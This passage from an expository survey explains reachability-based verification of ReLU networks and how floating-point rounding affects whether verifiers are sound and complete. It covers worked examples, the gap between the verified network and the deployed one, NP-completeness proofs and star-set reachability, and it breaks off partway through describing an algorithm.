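# Soundness and completeness of reachability algorithms for ReLU networks under floating-point error

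## ReLU networks, reachable outputs and floating-point numbers

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each label the image might carry. Its parameters come from training on examples, which doesn't guarantee how it behaves on other inputs. Neural network verification tries to provide that guarantee. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in some set. Running the network on each input is impractical because there are too many. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel already gives $2^{784}$ images to try.

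Reachability algorithms verify a network by working out which outputs it can produce from a set of inputs and checking whether any of them is forbidden. Their usual correctness proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers instead keep a fixed number of digits and round most results, both when they run the network and when they run the verification algorithm.

### The network and the question

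A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, describe each layer as a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function. For a ReLU network this gives

$$z_0 = x, \qquad a_\ell = W_\ell\, z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_\ell).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_\ell$ is a matrix of weights and $b_\ell$ is a vector of constants called biases. Each row of $W_\ell$ contains the weights of one neuron, which multiplies the previous layer's values by these weights, sums the products and adds its bias. ReLU (rectified linear unit) applies the function $\max(0, z)$ to each neuron's sum separately. The last layer normally has no ReLU, so its weighted sums are the output $y$.

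A ReLU is active when it outputs its input unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. The activation pattern of an input is the set of ReLUs that are active for it. Among inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, so the network is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on those inputs. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine, with up to $2^n$ pieces for $n$ hidden neurons, though many patterns may never occur.

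A very small example, which Singh and colleagues use as the opening layers of a larger one, has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

At the input (0.5, −0.75) the two sums are −0.25 and 1.25, so the first ReLU is inactive, the second is active, and $y = 1.25$. Across the four possible activation patterns, the output is $2x_1$ when both neurons are active, $x_1 + x_2$ when only $h_1$ is active, $x_1 - x_2$ when only $h_2$ is active, and 0 when neither is active.

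The allowed inputs here form an input box, meaning that each input ranges over its own interval. The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network can produce from the box. In the example, the reachable set is the interval [0, 2], because none of the four formulas exceeds 2, no output is negative, and setting $x_2 = 0$ while $x_1$ runs from 0 to 1 produces every value from 0 to 2. Larger networks have more complicated reachable sets, but *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that if the inputs form a union of polyhedra (regions with flat faces), then so do the outputs of every layer.

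A verification problem also specifies a forbidden region, a set of outputs that must not occur, which verifiers usually describe by linear inequalities. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) states the problem as deciding whether the network can map some vector in a given input set to a vector in a given output set. A verifier returns one of three verdicts.

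- **Safe**: no forbidden output is reachable. If the small network must avoid $y \ge 2.5$, it is safe. The closest reachable output is 2, and its distance from the forbidden region, the margin, is 0.5.
- **Unsafe**: some forbidden output is reachable. If the network must avoid $y \ge 1.5$, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample, because it gives $y = 2$.
- **Unknown**: the verifier could not decide. A crude one might observe that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 2, conclude that $y$ lies between 0 and 4, and be unable to rule out 2.5.

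The names vary. Liu and colleagues call the first two "holds" and "violated". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a specification in the field's annual competition describes a counterexample. Proving that nothing satisfies the specification therefore proves safety, which can confuse anyone who expects "satisfied" to be the good outcome. Each competition problem also has a time limit, and running out of time scores the same as "unknown".

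The property that verifiers most often check is robustness. A classifier produces one score per class and picks the highest; it is robust at an input $x^*$ if every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ gets the same class. When distance means the largest change to any single coordinate, the inputs within $\varepsilon$ form a box. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turn the rest of the question into a comparison with zero. Let $c$ be the class of $x^*$ and $f_i(x)$ the score of class $i$. They add one more affine layer, which computes

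$$g_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_i(x)$$

for each class $i$. If the right class scores 4.1 and a rival 3.8, the new output for that rival is 0.3. Robustness now reads: is every output at least 0 for every input in the box? The forbidden region is simply the set of outputs with a negative entry. (Liu and colleagues require the right class to win strictly, so the two versions differ when scores tie.)

### Floating-point numbers

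A binary floating-point number is scientific notation in base two with a limited number of digits. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, define it as a number of the form

$$M \cdot 2^{\,e-p+1},$$

where the significand $M$ is a whole number, positive or negative, of at most $p$ binary digits, and the exponent $e$ lies in a fixed range. The precision $p$ is 24 in binary32 ("single precision") and 53 in binary64 ("double precision").

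Floating-point numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the spacing doubles at each power. With $p = 3$, the numbers from 1 upwards are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, then 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, then 4, 5, 6, 7. In binary32, the gap is $2^{-23}$ just above 1. It grows to 1 just below $2^{24}$ and to 2 just above it, so binary32 cannot represent odd integers beyond $2^{24}$.

The exact sum or product of two floating-point numbers is usually not a floating-point number itself. For the four arithmetic operations and the square root, the IEEE-754 standard, in force since 1985, requires the machine to return the exact result rounded once. The default is rounding to nearest, with ties to even, which means that a result halfway between two neighbours is rounded to the one with the even significand. Directed rounding always rounds down or always rounds up. In the three-digit system, $1.25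 + 2.5 = 3.75$ lies halfway between 3.5 (significand 7) and 4 (significand 4). Rounding to nearest gives 4, rounding down gives 3.5 and rounding up gives 4. A program that rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up obtains an interval that is certain to contain the exact value.

The unit roundoff $u = 2^{-p}$ is the largest relative error of one operation rounded to nearest. Under directed rounding the error can reach twice that. Boldo and colleagues give these parameters for the common formats:

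| Format | $p$ | $u$ | Smallest positive | Smallest normal | Largest finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary16 | 11 | $2^{-11}$ | $5.96 \cdot 10^{-8}$ | $6.10 \cdot 10^{-5}$ | $6.55 \cdot 10^{4}$ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | $2^{-8}$ | $9.18 \cdot 10^{-41}$ | $1.18 \cdot 10^{-38}$ | $3.39 \cdot 10^{38}$ |
| binary32 | 24 | $2^{-24}$ | $1.40 \cdot 10^{-45}$ | $1.18 \cdot 10^{-38}$ | $3.40 \cdot 10^{38}$ |
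| binary64 | 53 | $2^{-53}$ | $4.94 \cdot 10^{-324}$ | $2.23 \cdot 10^{-308}$ | $1.80 \cdot 10^{308}$ |

The relative bound fails at both ends of the floating-point range. Between zero and the smallest normal number lie the subnormal numbers, which are evenly spaced. A product that lands there can lose most or all of its digits, and rounding to nearest guarantees only that the absolute error is at most half the smallest positive representable number. Sums and differences that land there are exact. However, some runtimes replace subnormal results with zero, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) notes, and bfloat16 hardware need not support subnormals. At the top of the range, a result that is too large overflows to infinity under rounding to nearest, and a later operation such as infinity minus infinity gives NaN ("not a number").

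ReLU causes no rounding because it returns either its argument or zero, so all the rounding in a ReLU network comes from the multiplications and additions in the weighted sums.

### One sum with several answers

Szász and colleagues use the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which equals 1 in real arithmetic, to show how much the number format matters.

Evaluating $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right in binary32 starts with $2^{24} + 1$, which lies halfway between the neighbours $2^{24}$ and $2^{24} + 2$. Their significands are $2^{23}$ and $2^{23} + 1$, and ties round to the even significand, so the sum becomes $2^{24}$. Subtracting $2^{24}$ then leaves 0. If the machine cancels the large terms first, it computes $2^{24} - 2^{24} = 0$ and then $0 + 1 = 1$, with no rounding. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on the order of the terms. Binary64 gives 1 in either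 order because it represents $2^{24} + 1$ exactly, but it still gives 0 for $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right.

With directed rounding, the left-to-right sum in binary32 is 0 when every step rounds down and 2 when every step rounds up. The interval [0, 2] contains the exact value, 1, but is not tight.

The absolute error of 1 comes from the first addition and is within the bound set by a unit roundoff of $2^{-24}$, because 1 is tiny relative to $2^{24}$. The subtraction then cancels the large terms but not the error. Such an error can change whether a ReLU is active. If we append a fourth term, −0.5, and pass the total through a ReLU, the total is 0.5 in real arithmetic and the neuron is active. In binary32, summing from left to right gives −0.5 and the neuron is inactive, so the two computations have different activation patterns for the same input.

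A network's weights determine neither the number format nor the order of additions. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the main machine-learning libraries default to 32-bit numbers, while specialised accelerators may favour 16-bit or even 8-bit ones. The order of additions depends on the hardware, the library and how many inputs the machine processes at once. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran five implementations of the same convolution layer (which applies one small set of weights across an image), all available in PyTorch, on the MNIST test images. Their errors usually differed after the first layer alone.

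### Where the rounding happens

Murray points out that rounding needs accounting for in two places: the verifier's own computation and the network's execution. They call for different remedies.

Rounding error in the verifier can make it compute the wrong output for a network. Suppose a verifier evaluates a neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, adding from left to right in binary32. It gets 0, but in the real-number network, meaning the network as a mathematical function, the neuron outputs 1. This matters in practice because many verifiers use an optimisation solver, and Jia and Rinard note that the usual solvers work directly in floating point and do not model real arithmetic exactly. A verifier can avoid this kind of error by computing with exact fractions, or by using directed rounding and accepting an interval as the result.

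Now suppose the verifier uses exact fractions and correctly finds 1. If the forbidden region is every output below 0.5, it returns "safe", which is true of the real-number network. The deployed network is the network as it runs on a machine, with a given number format, rounding mode and order of operations. If it adds from left to right in binary32, it outputs 0, which is forbidden. Szász and colleagues stress that full-precision verification does not help here, because it checks a different function from the one the machine computes.

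The same thing happens in the small network, which has no large weights. Let the forbidden region be $y > 2$, so that the real-number network is safe with a margin of zero, and let the machine run in binary32 with upward rounding. At the input $(1, 2^{-30})$, the first sum rounds up to $1 + 2^{-23}$ and the second rounds up to 1. Their total, $2 + 2^{-23}$, lies between two adjacent binary32 numbers and rounds up to $2 + 2^{-22}$, which is forbidden. Rounding to nearest gives exactly 2 at the same input. Rounding can also hide a violation, since a slightly negative output of the real-number network may come out as zero on the machine. The inputs also differ, because a real box contains points, such as one third, that no binary format can represent and that the deployed network will never receive.

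When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel of an image by at most $10^{-6}$, the output of a trained network jumped erratically, although no ReLU switched between active and inactive. The real-number network is affine on a single activation pattern, so the jumps could only come from rounding. Murray tested a verifier on three image classifiers running in binary32. The verifier computes in exact fractions, which removes the first source of error. For each classifier, a search found inputs that the verifier had declared robust and nearby inputs that contradicted this. But the distances were between about $4 \cdot 10^{-8}$ and $2 \cdot 10^{-6}$, far too small to matter for images. At the distances people normally verify, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no contradiction for these networks. Murray attributes this to the small rounding errors of these particular models, which the verifier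 does not check.

A verification problem, as usually written, does not specify whether it is about the network over the real numbers or its floating-point implementation. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for formalising networks in the proof assistant Lean, warns that a proof may be about one object while the deployed system executes another. The first version of VNN-LIB, the input language of most verifiers, could not express this distinction. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, to every declared input and output, and provides a separate form of query for networks over the real numbers.

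## What "sound" and "complete" mean, and for which network

Researchers describe their verifiers as sound, or as sound and complete. Both terms describe how a verifier's verdicts compare with the network's behavior, so their meaning depends on whether "the network" is the mathematical function or a program that rounds. The definition of "complete" also varies between papers.

### Verdicts

Take a network $N$, a set of allowed inputs $X$ and a forbidden region $B$. The reachable set is

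$$R_N(X) = \{N(x) : x \in X\},$$

and the property to prove is $R_N(X) \cap B = \varnothing$. One choice of $N$, $X$ and $B$ is an instance. A verifier is **sound** for $N$ if it returns "safe" only when the property is true of $N$. It is **complete** for $N$ if it always stops with either "safe" or "unsafe", and never returns "unsafe" when the property is true. A complete verifier therefore returns "safe" for every true property, and one that is also sound gives the right answer on every instance.

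Liu and colleagues use "complete" in two ways in their survey. In the introduction, an algorithm is complete if it reports that a property holds whenever it does. The formal definition requires that the solver never return "unknown" and that its "violated" answers be correct, with termination as a separate requirement. For a solver that always stops, the formal definition implies the one in the introduction, because "holds" is the only answer left for a true property. The converse fails because a solver that proves every true property may still return "unknown" on false ones. But if that solver is also sound and always stops, the difference is only in the labels, because any answer other than "holds" implies that the property is false.

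Other usages differ more. The developers of the verifier PyRAT, in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, call it complete for ReLU networks because it always returns true or false, given enough time. Jia and Rinard expect a complete verifier to produce either a proof or a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) calls an algorithm incomplete if it can prove only some of the true properties, and unsound if it can disprove only some of the false ones. By that definition, a search that reports only genuine counterexamples is "unsound", although it never gives a wrong answer.

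Either property is easy to achieve on its own. For example, a program that always returns "unknown" is sound for every network. Murray calls a certifier vacuous if it certifies no input. Murray's own certifier, which accounts for the rounding in the deployed network, is sound but vacuous when the network runs in binary16.

Completeness without soundness is just as easy to achieve. An attack searches for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient towards the forbidden region. Suppose a verifier attacks the deployed network and returns "unsafe" if it finds a forbidden output and "safe" otherwise. If the property holds for the deployed network, the attack finds nothing and the verifier returns "safe". The verifier never returns "unknown", and its "unsafe" verdicts are always right. It meets Liu and colleagues' definitions of completeness, but its "safe" verdict is wrong whenever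 the attack misses a forbidden output that exists.

### Reachable sets

Many algorithms compute a set $\tilde R$ and compare it with the forbidden region $B$. The set is a sound enclosure if $R_N(X) \subseteq \tilde R$, and exact if the two are equal. If an enclosure does not overlap $B$, neither does the reachable set, and "safe" is correct. If it does overlap $B$, the overlap may contain only outputs that the network never produces, so it justifies only the verdict "unknown". In the small network with reachable set [0, 2], the interval [0, 4] is an enclosure that overlaps the forbidden region $y \ge 2.5$, but the network produces none of the outputs in the overlap. Liu and colleagues let a solver return "violated" when an enclosure overlaps $B$, so their definition of completeness has to require that "violated" be correct.

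An under-approximation contains only outputs that the network does produce. If it overlaps $B$, the property is false; if it doesn't, nothing follows.

Whether a set is an enclosure also depends on the network. The interval [0, 2] is exact for the small real-number network, but it doesn't enclose the outputs of the same network in binary32 with upward rounding, which can produce $2 + 2^{-22}$. With rounding to nearest, [0, 2] is an enclosure, because the errors in the two hidden neurons add up to less than $2^{-23}$. That is half the gap between 2 and the next binary32 number, so the final addition never rounds to anything larger than 2. The interval is still not exact, because the binary32 network has only finitely many outputs.

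### Three networks to be right about

A claim of soundness or completeness can concern any of three targets.

- **The real-number network** maps real vectors to real vectors without rounding.
- **One fixed execution**, $N_e$, maps floating-point vectors to floating-point vectors. The label $e$ fixes the number format, the rounding mode and the order of every operation, so the same input always gives the same output.
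- **Every execution an environment allows** is a whole set of such functions, one for each $e$ in a set $E$. The set covers every order of operations, and every other choice, that the hardware and the library might make.

Manino and colleagues argue for verifying the implementation rather than the real-number network, so that the guarantee covers the function the machine executes. That requires knowing which function it is. Jia and Rinard point out that the usual robustness problem doesn't specify the network's computation at the bit level. They treat their five PyTorch implementations as five candidate definitions of that computation and search for counterexamples to each separately.

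Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity state the deployed problem for an environment. Let $\mathbb{F}^n$ be the set of input vectors whose entries are finite numbers in the deployed format, and let $g_i^{(e)}(x)$ be the output for rival class $i$ under execution $e$, which must not be negative. The question is whether

$$g_i^{(e)}(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in X \cap \mathbb{F}^n,\ \text{all } e \in E \text{ and all } i.$$

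They call a verifier practically sound if its "safe" verdicts are true in this sense, and theoretically sound if they are true of the real-number network. They also show that theoretically sound verifiers may not be practically sound, and attack several of them.

The intersection with $\mathbb{F}^n$ removes inputs that the machine cannot represent, and Murray's main theorem has the same restriction.

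A verifier that is sound for the whole environment is sound for each execution in it, but a verifier that is complete for the environment may not be complete for each execution. For example, if a property holds for one order of additions and fails for another, "unsafe" is correct for the environment but wrong for the execution where the property holds. The real-number network is not one of the executions in $E$, so a verdict about it applies to them only with a further argument, such as a margin larger than a proven bound on the rounding error.

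A single neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ in binary32, with rounding to nearest, shows how the three targets can disagree:

| Target | Output | "At least 1" | "At most 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-number network | 1 | true | false |
| Execution from left to right | 0 | false | true |
| Execution that cancels the large terms first | 1 | true | false |
| Environment that allows any order | 0 or 1 | false | false |

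A verifier that is sound and complete for the real-number network returns "safe" for "at least 1", which the left-to-right execution violates, and "unsafe" for "at most 0", which that execution satisfies. The verifier is therefore neither sound nor complete for the left-to-right execution, even though both answers are correct for the real-number network. If the order of additions can vary, neither property holds for every order, but "between 0 and 1" does.

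This can happen without large weights. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, the activation function $x/(|x|+1)$. In real arithmetic it never decreases as $x$ grows, but in binary32 it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15 + 3 \cdot 2^{-20}$, three representable numbers higher. The denominator at the higher input, $16 + 3 \cdot 2^{-20}$, is halfway between two binary32 numbers and rounds up, which makes the quotient slightly too small.

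Murray built networks in which rounding changes the classification of ordinary images. Starting from a classifier for MNIST, Murray added a bias of $10^6$ to every neuron in the last hidden layer and gave the output layer a bias that cancels it. In real arithmetic, the two additions have almost no effect. In binary32, the large values cause rounding errors in the output layer's sums, and these errors remain after the large values cancel. The exact-fraction certifier from Murray's other tests, which has a machine-checked proof of soundness for the real-number network, certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust at distance 0.3. For 24 of them, a search found another 8-bit image within that distance that the binary32 network classifies differently. With the same construction, the search refuted 204 verdicts for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (small colour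 photographs). The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples. The same search found no counterexamples for the naturally trained networks, but a certifier that models only real arithmetic cannot distinguish those networks from the ones Murray designed to fail.

### The implementation gap

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a verifier analyses and the network that runs. A developer trains a network $f$ and converts it to ONNX, a standard file format for exchanging networks. The verifier reads the converted network $f^*$, so any proof is about $f^*$. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that most publications implicitly assume that the guarantee extends to $f$, although there is no translation from $f^*$ back to $f$.

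Part of this gap comes from conversion, which is largely manual and unverified, so $f^*$ may differ from $f$ even in real arithmetic. The rest arises because ONNX doesn't fully specify how a network is computed. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, with no mathematical definition, and the format doesn't record the order of operations. The software that runs the file may merge neighbouring layers to save time, and may switch between several convolution algorithms on a graphics processor. The same ONNX file can therefore be executed in many ways, and the file alone doesn't determine which execution a verifier's result should hold for.

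Cordeiro and colleagues cite two figures for the overall effect of such differences: a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline. Neither isolates rounding in a trained network, because repeating the training can produce different weights and the pipeline figure includes camera noise. The argument doesn't really depend on the size of the effect, though, because a single exception falsifies a claim about all inputs.

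They would accept either verifying the program that actually runs or proving that guarantees about the verified network extend to its implementation. Software verifiers can in principle check the program itself, but they struggle with the size of neural network code. Converting the network to integer arithmetic removes some of the difficulty, because the order of additions then doesn't matter as long as nothing overflows. In the long term, they propose a single programming language for networks and specifications, in which each number's type determines what one may assume about it. The language would then reject a floating-point implementation of a specification that assumed real numbers. Every numerical library that the program calls would also need to be verified, and they concede that such a language would be difficult to build.

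### Checking an unsafe verdict

A safe verdict covers every input in $X$, so no single run of the network can confirm it. An unsafe verdict needs only one counterexample, an input whose output is forbidden. If the verifier supplies one, anyone can check it by running the deployed network. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that proving safety is harder because the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. A proof of safety is therefore more complicated than a counterexample, and checking it takes a more complicated program.

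The annual verification competition relies on this asymmetry. When tools disagree, Kaulen and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation. In 2025 some tools left out the output for their counterexample, or reported one that differed from that of onnxruntime, a program that runs ONNX files. The organisers discarded all the reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs with onnxruntime. A disputed unsafe verdict thus had to be true of one particular floating-point execution. Safe verdicts were not tested this way unless another tool found a valid counterexample, although an incorrect result loses 150 points and a correct one earns only 10.

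The check has to cover the input as well as the output, because converting a real-valued counterexample to the machine's format may push it outside the allowed set. Jia and Rinard require their inputs to satisfy the distance limit in both binary32 and binary64, because the solver inside the verifier they attack works in binary64. Murray checks the distance between each pair of inputs using exact fractions, and compares squared distances to avoid computing a square root.

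Sometimes no representable counterexample exists at all. Consider a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 2,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - 2^{-24},$$

and forbid every output between $-2^{-25}$ and $2^{-25}$. In real arithmetic the property is false, because $x = 1 + 2^{-24}$ gives $y = 0$. Every real counterexample lies strictly between 1 and $1 + 2^{-23}$, which are neighbours in binary32. At those two inputs the machine computes exactly $-2^{-24}$ and $2^{-24}$, both of which are allowed, and no other binary32 input comes closer to zero. "Unsafe" is right for the real-number network and wrong for the deployed one, even though rounding has changed none of the outputs near the forbidden region. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers have met counterexamples in some competition benchmarks that may not exist in the floating-point network.

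A counterexample can also be irrelevant even if it is representable. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Verification takes more computation when only those two values are allowed, so the specification usually allows the whole interval between them, including meaningless values such as 0.97.

If a counterexample fails the check, the verdict for the deployed network becomes "unknown", since some other input may still violate the property. When the environment allows several executions, one run with a forbidden output confirms the counterexample, but a run with an allowed output doesn't rule it out, because a different order of additions might give a forbidden output.

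### Completeness up to a margin

Completeness is hardest to achieve when a property is only just true. Bunel and colleagues rewrite each problem so that the network has a single output and the property is that this output is always positive. The smallest output over $X$ is then the margin by which the property holds. In their example, two ReLUs compute $y = -|x_1 + x_2|$ for inputs between −2 and 2, and the property is $y > -5$. The new output is $y + 5$, and its minimum, 1, is the margin.

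Their algorithm finds the minimum by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and computes a lower and an upper bound on the minimum in each. It discards every case whose lower bound is above the best upper bound so far, and stops once the overall bounds are within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of each other. If the margin is larger than $\varepsilon$, the final lower bound is positive and the property is proved. If the margin is smaller, the bounds may lie on either side of zero, in which case they give the minimum to within $\varepsilon$ but don't determine its sign. When only the sign matters, the algorithm can instead discard each case as soon as its lower bound is above zero.

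*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) makes this kind of limitation precise for a verifier called Charon. Charon first uses gradient search to look for an input $x_*$ at which the correct class has the smallest lead over its rivals. If the lead there is zero or negative, $x_*$ is a counterexample. Otherwise Charon computes an enclosure of the outputs, and if that doesn't prove the property, it splits the input region and repeats the process on each part. This might never stop, because gradient search can keep missing a real counterexample however small the region becomes. Charon therefore also stops if the lead at $x_*$ is at most some small $\delta > 0$. Such an input is called a $\delta$-counterexample because it violates the property or comes within $\delta$ of doing so.

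The proof that Charon now stops needs two assumptions. Each split must shrink the diameter of the region by at least a factor $\lambda < 1$, and the diameter of the enclosure must be at most a constant $K_N$ times that of the region. If the original region has diameter $D$, then after $k$ splits the enclosure has diameter at most $K_N \lambda^k D$, and the lead of one class over another varies within it by at most twice that. Suppose $k$ is large enough that

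$$2 K_N \lambda^k D \le \delta.$$

If the lead at $x_*$ is at most $\delta$, Charon returns $x_*$. If it is larger, the lead stays positive throughout the enclosure, and Charon proves the region safe.

The guarantee is weak for high-dimensional inputs. Halving the longest side of a box with 784 dimensions ensures only that $\lambda \approx 0.9995$, so in the worst case, making $\delta$ ten times smaller adds about 4,800 levels of splitting.

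With this change, Charon is sound for the real-number network, provided that its enclosures are sound, and complete up to the margin $\delta$, meaning that it proves every property that holds with a margin above $\delta$. If a property holds with a smaller margin, Charon may prove it or return a $\delta$-counterexample, so a $\delta$-counterexample doesn't show that the property is false. Choosing a very small $\delta$ doesn't help with the deployed network, because once the margin is below the network's rounding error, the real-number verdict no longer determines whether the deployed network satisfies the property.

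For a fixed floating-point execution, completeness needs no margin in principle, because there are finitely many inputs and a program could try them all. Manino and colleagues used brute force to establish the correct verdicts for their benchmark programs on single mathematical and activation functions. A computer can enumerate the bit patterns of one binary32 input, which number about 4.3 billion, but two inputs have about $1.8 \cdot 10^{19}$ combinations.

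## Exact reachability over the real numbers

Some verifiers are both sound and complete for the real-number network. They use the fact that a ReLU network is affine on the inputs that share an activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, checking whether a forbidden output is reachable is a linear program (LP), which means finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, possibly while maximising a linear function. Solvers handle large LPs well, but there can be many patterns, and exact algorithms differ mainly in how many they have to examine.

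### The activation-pattern argument

Take a network $N$ with $n$ hidden ReLUs, and suppose that linear inequalities describe both the input set $X$ and the forbidden region $B$. Write a pattern as a string $s$ of $n$ bits, with $s_j = 1$ if ReLU $j$ is active. Build a new network $N_s$ by putting the identity in place of each active ReLU and the constant zero in place of each inactive one. Every neuron's weighted sum in $N_s$ is then an affine function $a_j^s(x)$ of the input, and the inputs that fit the pattern form a polytope:

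$$P_s = \{x \in X : a_j^s(x) \ge 0 \text{ if } s_j = 1,\ \ a_j^s(x) \le 0 \text{ if } s_j = 0\}.$$

The two networks agree on $P_s$ because, layer by layer, each ReLU receives a number with the sign specified by $s$ and so gives the same output in both. An input that makes some sum exactly zero belongs to more than one polytope, but the networks still agree there because both versions of the ReLU output zero.

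The simplest exact algorithm solves one LP per pattern, looking for an $x$ in $P_s$ with $N_s(x)$ in $B$. It returns "unsafe" if it finds one and "safe" if every LP is infeasible. It is sound because any input with a forbidden output has some pattern, and the LP for that pattern is feasible. It is complete because any LP solution is an input with a forbidden output, so "unsafe" is never wrong. It terminates because there are at most $2^n$ patterns. All three proofs assume that the solver solves every LP exactly.

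For the small network, the four patterns give:

| Active ReLUs | Inputs | Output | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $x_1 \ge \lvert x_2 \rvert$ | $2x_1$ | [0, 2] |
| $h_1$ only | $x_2 \ge \lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | [0, 2] |
| $h_2$ only | $x_2 \le -\lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | [0, 2] |
| neither | $x_1 \le -\lvert x_2 \rvert$ | 0 | {0} |

The union of the ranges is the exact reachable set, [0, 2]. The interval bounds, [0, 4], can't prove that $y \le 3$, because they let both neurons equal 2 at once, which would require $x_1 = 2$. Proving it takes either a case split or a relaxation that tracks how the two neurons depend on the same inputs.

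### NP-completeness

Four LPs are easy to solve, but the maximum number of patterns doubles with each hidden neuron. The field's standard test networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 hidden neurons, so it can have up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \cdot 10^{90}$.

Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output region is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also reduces to it. The claim is right, but Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which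 they expanded into *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

Katz and colleagues argue that the problem is in NP because a counterexample can be checked by running the network on it. This requires some counterexample to have only polynomially many digits, and they give no bound. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the certificate. It takes $n$ bits, one per ReLU, and fixing it leaves an LP, which can be solved in polynomial time. The missing bound follows because an LP with rational coefficients that has a solution also has one with polynomially many digits, though that may still be far more than the 24 significant bits of a binary32 number. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is.

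The other half reduces 3-SAT to reachability. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Represent true by 1 and false by 0, and a negated variable by $1 - x$. If the three terms of a clause are $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

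is 0 if at least one term is 1, and 1 if all three are 0. The difficulty is that the network's inputs are real numbers, so something has to rule out values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues add the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon)$ for each variable and require it to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, which they say forces $x$ to within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. In fact every $x$ between 0 and 1 passes this test. Sälzer and Lange replace it with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$, which equals $|x - \tfrac12|$ and reaches $\tfrac12$ only at 0 and 1. For $k$ variables and $m$ clauses, a network with a single hidden layer can then compute

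$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_{j1} - q_{j2} - q_{j3}).$$

The output never exceeds $k/2$. It equals $k/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so the network can reach $k/2$ if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Reachability is therefore hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a box of inputs. Sälzer and Lange also prove that it is hard for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number.

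These are worst cases. Most of the $2^n$ patterns usually match no input, and practical algorithms are designed to avoid spending time on them.

### Star sets and path enumeration

One way to skip the empty patterns is to push the whole input set through the network, one neuron at a time, and split it only where a ReLU could go either way. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, do this with star sets. A star is a set of the form

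$$\{\,c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\},$$

where $c$ is a vector called the centre, $V$ is a matrix and the inequalities $C\alpha \le d$ confine the variables $\alpha$ to a polytope. At the start, $c$ is zero, $V$ is the identity and the inequalities are those of the input set, so $\alpha$ is simply the network's input. It remains so throughout, while $c$ and $V$ record the affine function that the network has computed so far. The algorithm then works as follows.

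1. **Affine step.** For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, replace $c$ by $Wc + b$ and $V$ by $WV$. The inequalities don't change.
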